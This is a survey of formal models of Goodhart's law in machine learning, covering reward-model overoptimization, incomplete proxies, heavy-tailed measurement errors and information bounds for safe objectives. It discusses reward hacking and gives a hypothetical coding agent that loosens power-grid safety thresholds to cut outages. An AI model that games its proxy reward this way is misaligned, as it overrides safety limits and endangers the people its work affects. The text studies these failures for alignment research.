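# Formal models of Goodhart's law in machine learning and reinforcement learning

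## Goodhart's law, overfitting and the "strong version"

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it more narrowly in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom: a statistical pattern that has held in the past "will tend to collapse" once policymakers lean on it to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that two quantities move together, try to steer one by changing the other, and find that they no longer move together. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). She credited Keith Hoskin, who had applied Goodhart's point to accountability in general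 the year before.

Both statements describe a relationship that deteriorates, but they don't specify what happens to what people originally wanted, which might keep improving more slowly than the measure, stall, or get worse. Finding out which requires a model that specifies four things the adage leaves open: the true goal (what the designer wants), the proxy (the measurable stand-in), the optimization pressure (how hard someone pushes the proxy, and by what means), and the source of the gap between proxy and goal.

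Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave a bare version of such a model. A system can be in various states s. Each state has a true value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). A regulator who can see only M picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) is at least c, so raising c raises the pressure. Everything then depends on the error, M minus G, and on how it arises. They distinguish four variants:

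- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into unusual states, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them.
- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own break the link, as in the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and got cobra breeders.

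Goodhart returned to the adversarial case nearly half a century later. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a scoring rule to unmanipulated past data and publishes it. People then alter their own inputs, at a cost, to get a better score. In the simplest version, this raises every score by the sum of the rule's squared coefficients divided by a cost parameter. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract the excess in advance, but people still manipulate their inputs because anyone who stopped would score lower.

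The regressional variant is simple enough to work through here. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets tall players, some of whom play badly. Suppose that the true goal and the noise are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that both average zero. Then among options with proxy value m, the expected true value is

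m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An option that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average, and an option that scores 8 is worth 4. The average shortfall doubles from 2 to 4, but the true value still rises. With normal noise, stronger selection increases the average shortfall but never lowers the average true value. Multiplying each score by the right fraction corrects the overestimate, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to overcome.

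### Sohl-Dickstein's strong version

In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued for a harsher version of Goodhart's law. He starts with ordinary model training, such as building an image classifier to label new photographs correctly. The true goal is accuracy on a test set, a collection of images that the model never sees in training. Training on those images would be cheating, so the researcher uses a different collection, the training data. The researcher also needs a substitute for accuracy, because the usual training method, gradient descent, makes small changes to each parameter in whichever direction improves the score. This requires a score that changes smoothly, and accuracy changes in jumps, so the researcher uses a smooth loss function instead. The model therefore optimizes a proxy objective on a proxy dataset.

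At first, training improves a model's performance on both the training data and the test data. Once the model has learned what the two datasets have in common, it starts fitting accidents of the training examples, so training performance keeps improving while test performance stalls. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and Sohl-Dickstein counts it as a case of Goodhart's law.

Keep going, he continues, and test performance often gets worse, sometimes without limit. This is what he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law: when someone effectively optimizes a measure, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". By worse he means much worse "than if you had done nothing at all". (Others use the word differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law strong when proxy and true goal are negatively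 correlated among the highest proxy values.)

Sohl-Dickstein thinks this phenomenon had no name before, and his footnotes distinguish it from two related ideas. Overfitting, strictly speaking, is a gap between performance on training data and on test data. A classifier that gets 99% of its training images right and 90% of its test images right has overfitted, but may still be the best classifier anyone has built. The optimizer's curse is a gap between estimated and actual value. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate was too high, and so gets less than expected. This explains why a score of 8 delivers only 4 in the coach example, but not why the 4 would turn into minus 4. Sohl-Dickstein rejects an older term, "Goodhart's curse", because its definition includes the optimizer's curse as the cause.

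His own proposed cause is a model whose capacity closely matches the complexity of the proxy task. He illustrates this with a toy experiment in which three models learn to map one number, x, to another, y, from the same 10 points. Each is a linear random feature model, which passes x through a fixed set of random functions and learns only a weight for each. The number of parameters is the number of weights.

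With 4 parameters, the model can't pass through all ten points, so it draws a smooth curve near them. With 10 parameters, there is generally exactly one solution that fits every point, and it may need huge positive and negative weights that cancel only at those points. The curve then behaves wildly away from them, so its prediction for a new x would be extremely poor. With 10,000 parameters, infinitely many solutions fit all ten points, and the fitted curve is smooth.

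This effect is real, but it doesn't fit well with the claim it is meant to support. The experiment varies capacity. The 10-parameter and 10,000-parameter models both fit every training point, so both score perfectly on the proxy, but only one fails on the goal. How effectively someone optimizes the proxy therefore can't determine whether the goal suffers.

The second half of the essay carries remedies over from machine learning to institutions:

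| Remedy | In machine learning | Suggestions elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring the proxy closer to the goal | Collect training examples that resemble the conditions of use | Change laws, incentives and social norms |
| Penalize extremes (regularization) | Charge the model for large parameters | A small cost for every email; court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files |
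| Add noise | Jitter the inputs, parameters and internal state | Quizzes at random times; random delays of about a second on securities trades |
| Stop early | Halt when performance on a third, held-out dataset starts to worsen | Suspend trading when volatility passes a threshold |
| Reduce capacity | Use a model too small to overfit | Campaign finance limits; a cap on the compute used to train AI |
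| Increase capacity | Use a model so large that it can fit the training data without doing worse elsewhere | Basic research in clean energy; an end to all privacy, so that everyone can trust everyone |

Sohl-Dickstein rates early stopping as the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting, and in reinforcement learning it can come with a guarantee. The last two rows recommend opposite changes in capacity. The toy experiment supports both, since moving away from 10 parameters in either direction helps. Sohl-Dickstein writes that adding capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning and is also the easiest option. For institutions with misaligned goals, he calls it a terrible idea, and he describes his own no-privacy example as dystopian. Which row applies depends on whether an institution's capacity is above or below the worst level, and nobody knows how to count the parameters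 of an institution such as a school system.

The essay is an analogy and contains no theorem. Sohl-Dickstein invites others to build the mathematical bridges from overfitting to economics and political science, and calls his list of social examples "possibly facile". Still, his main text describes the phenomenon as extremely general, with the choice of goal, proxy and architecture mostly not mattering. In the footnotes he grants that this glosses over a lot of variation between undersized, matched and oversized models, and that why goals get worse is not fully understood. Oversized models are an awkward exception to the general claim because the field has been moving toward them.

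A bigger problem is the baseline. The strong version, as he defines it, requires the outcome to become worse than it was at the start, not just worse than its best point along the way. One of his examples has a healthy population as the goal, access to nutrient-rich food as the proxy, and an obesity epidemic as the result. Obesity may well be worse than the healthiest point, but it is hardly worse than having no food. The image classifier example has the same problem. An untrained model that guesses among ten labels is right a tenth of the time, and an overfitted one usually does far better. Test loss can grow without limit because loss functions penalize confident mistakes heavily, but accuracy is bounded. The essay makes a good case that too much optimization often undoes part of what earlier optimization gained, but the strong version needs evidence that the outcome ends up worse than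 where it began.

### The rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which came out the same autumn as the essay. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. The reward model is the proxy for the true goal, people's preferences, which are expensive to measure repeatedly.

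Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

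To compare runs they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score goes on climbing. They arrived at the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held up. That makes it a genuine prediction, which is rarer in this literature than one would like.

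The formulas also predict when optimization leaves the model worse than it started, because they set the starting model's score to zero. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the return to zero comes at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond that, the formulas predict that the score drops below its starting value and keeps falling without limit, which is the strong version in Sohl-Dickstein's sense. But this is extrapolation, about which Gao and colleagues advise caution.

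Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under pressure. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and beyond that more data helped. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the process but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The usual restraint, a penalty on KL divergence during training, turned out to work only like early stopping: at any given divergence the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. (They note that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.)

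Normally distributed noise can't produce the fall, as the arithmetic in the coach example shows, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model learns that longer is better, and the language model then writes past the length at which that stops being true. They did not expect to see the adversarial variant, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. The design also leaves out one source of error, the difference between what human judges choose and what they want, because a gold model has no such difference by construction.

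The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than the formula's logarithm.

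Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one. It models optimization as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. A limit of K on the KL divergence allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't inform a choice among more than that. The tighter of these two limits determines the achievable gain, which grows like √min(log M, K). In practice, the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks over-optimization.

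They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. On 128 fresh prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers each, they recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n sampling, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better than √log M. So the peak does not grow in proportion to M or √M, but the case for √log M over log M rests on the theory and on the two larger proxies, where √log M fit clearly better with clean labels. Either way, the peak rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

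Aouad and colleagues again used a model as the judge, and they selected among or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model. In their proof, the ideal proxy assigns each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons seen so far. As the limit on divergence is loosened, the expected true reward from optimizing that proxy levels off and never drops. A drop like the one in the 2022 curves requires a proxy that departs from this ideal, as a trained reward model can when it scores answers unlike any in its data.

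## Goals that leave something out

The reward models in the language-model experiments were inaccurate on answers unlike those in their training data. A proxy that accurately measures everything it covers can still cause harm if it leaves out something people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system optimizing only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model to find out when optimizing an incomplete proxy must cause harm.

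In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. A state s gives each attribute a value, and the true utility U(s) rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value b_i. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy for U depends on just J of the L attributes. The robot changes the state gradually and pushes the proxy toward its highest feasible value, or up without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes.

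Their Theorem 1 states that if the state converges to some s*, then s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the proxy omits, meaning each omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have stopped at s*.

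The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort toward the tasks their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply that model to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which an evaluator scores, and they prove that the unscored dimensions get too little effort. For example, suppose there are two equally important dimensions, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the agent's objective gives equal weight to the score and to true quality. If the evaluator scores only one dimension, that dimension gets 80% of the effort, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. The model doesn't address whether anyone ends up worse off than at the start.

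### When an omission must do damage

An attribute at its floor may be a price worth paying, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. To identify the cases where it isn't, they call optimization u-costly if it eventually takes true utility down to u or below. By their Theorem 2, the following conditions are equivalent:

- For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every level u, every incomplete proxy (continuous, and rising with each attribute it mentions) and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

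A compact set here is one that includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, then, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below u. The floors are not part of this condition and enter only through B.

The proof that compactness leads to damage starts from the fact that, if the set is compact, the proxy reaches a maximum somewhere in it. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from its value at that point frees resources for a mentioned attribute, which raises the proxy above its maximum in the set. A robot that keeps increasing the proxy therefore has to leave the set, and utility drops below u. The robot can do this only if the floor is low enough to allow the further decrease in the omitted attribute.

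Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue and engagement as the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting values, but (1, 1, 7, 7) fits their description of a platform that begins with high diversity and well-being. Set the floors at zero, take the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy, and let the robot treat the two mentioned attributes alike and the two omitted ones alike:

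| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises with the proxy until (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state, and then falls. At (7, 7, 1, 1), where the proxy is at 99% of its maximum, true utility is back to its starting value, so all of the net harm comes from the last 1%.

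The final loss is modest, from 16 to 14.1, and it can't get bigger because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but this isn't quite right. The theorem needs a cost that rises with every attribute, but a sum of squares rises as an attribute falls below zero, so lowering the attribute there uses up resources instead of freeing them.

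A loss without limit requires a different constraint. Take two attributes, x and y, with utility x + y, the constraint e^x + e^y ≤ 2, no floors, and x as the proxy. The best state is (0, 0), where utility is 0. The constraint keeps x below about 0.693, and as x approaches that limit, y must fall without limit. At x = 0.69, y can be no higher than about −5.07, and at x = 0.6931, no higher than about −9.27. This is the strong version as Sohl-Dickstein states it, an outcome much worse than doing nothing, and x gains less than 0.7. If y has a low floor b, utility stops falling at about b + 0.69, so getting it below −100 requires a floor below about −100.7. The "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the paper's abstract therefore requires arbitrarily low floors.

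Suppose utility is 2x + y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 1, and the proxy is again x. At the constraint, each unit added to x raises utility by 2 and takes away a unit of y, which lowers utility by 1. Utility therefore rises for as long as the robot keeps going, so the proxy never fails, and lowering the minimum value of y only improves the result. Compactness fails here because the robot can increase x and decrease y forever without violating the constraint or lowering utility. In the same world, y would be a terrible proxy, since each unit added to y raises utility by 1 but takes away a unit of x, which lowers it by 2. Theorem 2 is about all incomplete proxies at once, so where compactness fails, at least one proxy escapes the guarantee of damage, but others can still be ruinous.

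Diminishing returns account for the difference between the last two examples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. With the exponential constraint, the sensitivity of x is e^(−x), which shrinks as x grows. With the linear one it is 2 forever. They prove that compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the cost of a further unit never drops below some positive amount. (These conditions are sufficient but not necessary: the exponential example breaks the one about cost and is compact anyway.)

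### Objections to compactness

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth finds it too weak because it doesn't ensure that utility ends below its starting point. A platform that starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), with utility 12 and resources to spare, would also end at 14.1 and be better off. Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If an S-shaped curve squeezes the platform's utility into the range between 0 and 1, every state keeps its rank, so the robot still ends in a worse state than (1, 1, 7, 7). But utility can no longer be arbitrarily bad, which is enough to break compactness in a model whose attributes can fall without limit.

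Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a robot whose state converges leaves the person worse off than at the start. The condition depends only on the ranking of states, so it can also be used when utilities have a lower limit. I think it's the better explanation, though it is stronger than necessary.

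At (1, 1, 7, 7), for instance, the platform could give up well-being alone and still increase utility, since (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) has a utility of about 17.3. The same is true of giving up diversity alone. Actual Balance therefore fails, but the robot still ends with a utility below 16 because it gives up both.

Listing every attribute isn't enough to prevent this. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that if the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to end with true utility at or below a given level if and only if the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls, includes a state with true utility that low. On the recommender platform, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier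 and has a utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 that results from leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but don't show how likely training is to produce one.

### Remedies and what they assume

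Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several ways out. For all of them they assume compactness, smooth functions, a concave U and a convex C.

The simplest remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. The proxy is then the true utility function with those attributes frozen at their current values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is safe but may achieve nothing. At (1, 1, 7, 7), for example, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of resources, and revenue and engagement already make the best use of the other 2. Holding the omitted attributes fixed is also hard, because the robot has to avoid disturbing attributes that nobody has listed for it.

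Another remedy is for the person to check the state at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which might raise an attribute that the proxy mentions at a tiny rate ε while lowering one that it omits at the rate 1/ε. The proxy goes up, as required, but for small enough ε the person ends up worse off however briefly the robot runs. The best the person can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the robot off at once.

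That robot destroys resources, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming an *efficient* robot. An efficient robot never moves to a state if another feasible state would score at least as well on the proxy while disturbing the attributes less. It may still cut diversity, but only when that allows more revenue or engagement. Since resources then move from omitted attributes to mentioned ones, the person gains whenever the mentioned attributes have the higher sensitivities. They prove (Theorem 3) that if the proxy covers the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities, then within some neighborhood of the current state, every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

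On the recommender platform, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s_i is 1/(2s_i). At (1, 1, 7, 7), this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is initially the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity.

The person can repeat the procedure with a new proxy each time, as long as the robot moves slowly enough between updates. The guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which can happen far from the optimum. Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), with a utility of 12.85, and a proxy can cover two attributes. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no pair is safe to choose, even though a utility of 20 is possible.

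Combining the two remedies solves this. The proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. From (1, 1, 1, 9.85), it first trades well-being for revenue and reaches (7, 1, 1, 7), with a utility of 16. Trading revenue for engagement then raises utility to 18 at (5, 5, 1, 7), and trading well-being for diversity raises it to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to an optimal state.

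Neth objects that picking attributes by sensitivity requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do this. A more modest policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but the harm may show up late or have a cause other than the proxy, and the AI system has to let people switch it off.

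### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure incompleteness in bits instead of attributes. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must carry before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must fix the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

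True rewards lie between −1 and 1 in this model, so losses can't be unlimited, and Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by means of two baselines:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the goal. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function that carries no information about the true one. Such an agent may rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

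They expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. A catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ/2 and V₀, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. To stay above V†, they prove, a proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome: the probability that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would reach it, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability V̄ + σ/2.

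The proxy can be thought of as a ranked list of outcomes. The agent goes down the list until it reaches one it can bring about. The designer doesn't know in advance which one that will be, so roughly the first 1/p entries have to be safe. D is roughly the number of bits needed to make one entry safe, and it grows as safe outcomes get rarer.

For example, let V† be 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 be 0.001, and p be one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The largest set of comparisons that Aouad and colleagues used, 300,000 choices between two answers, contains at most 300,000 bits, far fewer than the proxy needs. However, a reward model built on a pretrained language model may also draw on what ordinary text reveals about human preferences.

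Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for their coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes. They assume that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its description. D reaches a terabyte only if safe outcomes are rarer than about one in 2^(8 trillion).

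The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that what people value is independent of what is attainable. Independent rewards make generalization impossible, because learning that one outcome is terrible provides no information about an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The same bound holds, but p is now the attainability of a whole group.

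The argument that p would stay tiny depends on the assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, but a broad group may contain both kinds. A capable agent could probably bring about some version of "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" in almost any environment. If p for that group were 0.5, the bound in the example would drop from 4 billion bits to 8. A lower bound of 8 bits doesn't show that 8 bits are enough, but it no longer gives any reason to expect catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how well a proxy can generalize, which the theorem fixes by assumption.

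Under what Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, an agent with limited capability can benefit from a proxy that carries very little information. The agent starts from an even mix of the best uninformed policies and incurs a penalty for KL divergence from that mix, while a parameter λ sets the optimization pressure. If some of these starting policies are truly better than others at least some of the time, then for any K, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most K bits and a value of λ at which the agent does better than V₀. If K is also below the catastrophe bound and that theorem's assumptions hold, fully optimizing the same proxy would be catastrophic.

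The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, where η is a small positive number. As the optimization pressure λ rises from zero, the noise cancels out on average, and true reward at first grows at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This shows only that some low-information proxy is useful under light pressure. A proxy that reversed the true reward would do harm from the first step. The theorem also does not give a safe value for λ, so a designer still has to find one.

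## Measures with rare large errors

Normally distributed noise shrinks the gains from selection but never reverses them, as the coach example showed. A measure that is accurate for almost every candidate and badly wrong for a few can behave very differently. Suppose that the true goal G is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is equally likely. The measure M equals G, except that a random one candidate in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake. Someone who sees only M keeps the highest scorers:

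| Share kept | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 3% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.95 |

Every candidate in the top 0.1% is there because of an error in its score, so average G returns to its value before selection. Stricter selection then raises the average again, because every error adds exactly 10 points and so the candidates with errors are ranked by G.

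### How fast large errors become rare

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze errors with no such upper bound. They write M = G + error, assume at first that the error is independent of G, and model optimization as keeping the top fraction α of candidates by M.

To see why the type of error matters, compare a candidate with G = 1 to one with G = 0 when the passing score is m. The first needs an error of at least m − 1 and the second needs at least m, so the better candidate has an advantage. The advantage may or may not last as m rises:

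| Error | How many times likelier the better candidate is to pass | Average G under ever stricter selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 at m = 3; 110 at m = 5 | Rises to 1 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 at every m above 1 | Levels off at 0.58 |
| Power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ | 1.37 at m = 10; 1.03 at m = 100 | Returns to 0.5 |

The level of the exponential plateau depends on the size of the errors. If they average 0.1 instead of 1, it is 0.90.

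With a power law, as the passing score rises, the average G first climbs, almost to 1 if the errors are small, then falls back to 0.5 and stays there. During the fall, M and G are negatively correlated among the survivors, because candidates with a lower G need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, candidates that need larger errors tend to exceed the passing score by more. At a passing score of 10, survivors with G = 0 have an average score of 15, and survivors with G = 1 have an average of 14.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation can be as low as about −1/2.

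They call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law, although it can occur when the goal ends up no worse than at the start. If the error is independent of the goal, selection cannot make the goal worse on average than it was at the start. Whatever the error's distribution, a candidate with a higher G is at least as likely to pass any threshold, so the candidates that pass are on average at least as good as the whole pool. The strong version in Sohl-Dickstein's sense is an outcome worse than doing nothing, and it therefore requires an error that depends on the goal.

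If the goal G and the error both follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation between the score and G among top candidates tends to 1, because an extreme score usually comes from an extreme G. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tested a log-normal error (one whose logarithm is normally distributed) numerically, with a uniform goal. The average G rose, fell, and rose again to a new high. They have no proof for this case, but the average must eventually return to 0.5, because a log-normal tail is heavy enough that the better candidate's advantage disappears as m grows.

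They suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between M and G across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about half of them. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This guide is very rough. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the trouble starts at about one candidate in four million, while the guide gives one in 256.

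Combining several measures may help, but their average is as heavy-tailed as the most heavy-tailed of them. Suppose three independent measures each have the 10-point error on one candidate in 1,000. Averaging them puts about three candidates in 1,000 above everyone else, which is worse than using one measure. Taking the median instead puts only about three in a million there, because two measures must have the error on the same candidate.

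### Errors that depend on the goal

Theorem 6 of the same paper drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal G, and gives an example in which G falls without limit as selection for high scores gets stronger. In the example, G is never above 0 and averages −1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but its tail gets heavier as G gets worse, so the highest scores go to increasingly bad candidates. Checking the error's mean and variance at each value of G would not reveal the problem.

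The fall is extremely slow, though. Very bad candidates are more likely to pass because their tails are heavier, but they are also exponentially rare. Together, these effects put the typical survivor at roughly 1 − √(log m). Raising the passing score m from a thousand to a million lowers this by only about 1.

Their recommender simulation is closer to practice. A user has a fixed taste, but what the user asks for drifts toward whatever the system has already shown. After each item the user asks for more or less of some quality, and the algorithm adjusts by a step whose size is its only parameter. The measure and the goal both add up how closely the items match the user's current taste over 100 rounds. But the measure gives the fixed taste ten times its real weight, so it underestimates the drift.

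The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 random step sizes, but the algorithm with the highest measure scored only 986 on the true goal, when 56,539 was possible. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which awards 100,000 points for a single perfect match and lets a few near-perfect rounds make up most of the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

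Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study dependent errors more generally. They also separate two things that the earlier definition ran together, the loss of correlation and the loss of value:

| Outcome | What happens under ever stricter selection | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Correlation stays positive and the goal reaches its maximum | Power-law goal with a lighter-tailed error |
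| Benign | Correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Uniform goal with an exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Theorem 6 |

The definition of "strong" is now much stricter, so a uniform goal with a power-law error, which counted as a strong case in 2024, counts as a weak one here.

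The benign case has a short derivation that works for dependent errors too. Suppose that G and M are jointly normal with zero means, and let k = Cov(G, M)/Var(M). The difference G − kM has zero covariance with M, and for jointly normal variables this means that it is independent of M. It therefore averages zero whatever M is, which gives

E[G | M = m] = m × Cov(G, M)/Var(M).

Because the slope is constant, optimizing a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal keeps helping at the same rate indefinitely, while optimizing a negatively correlated one does harm from the first step.

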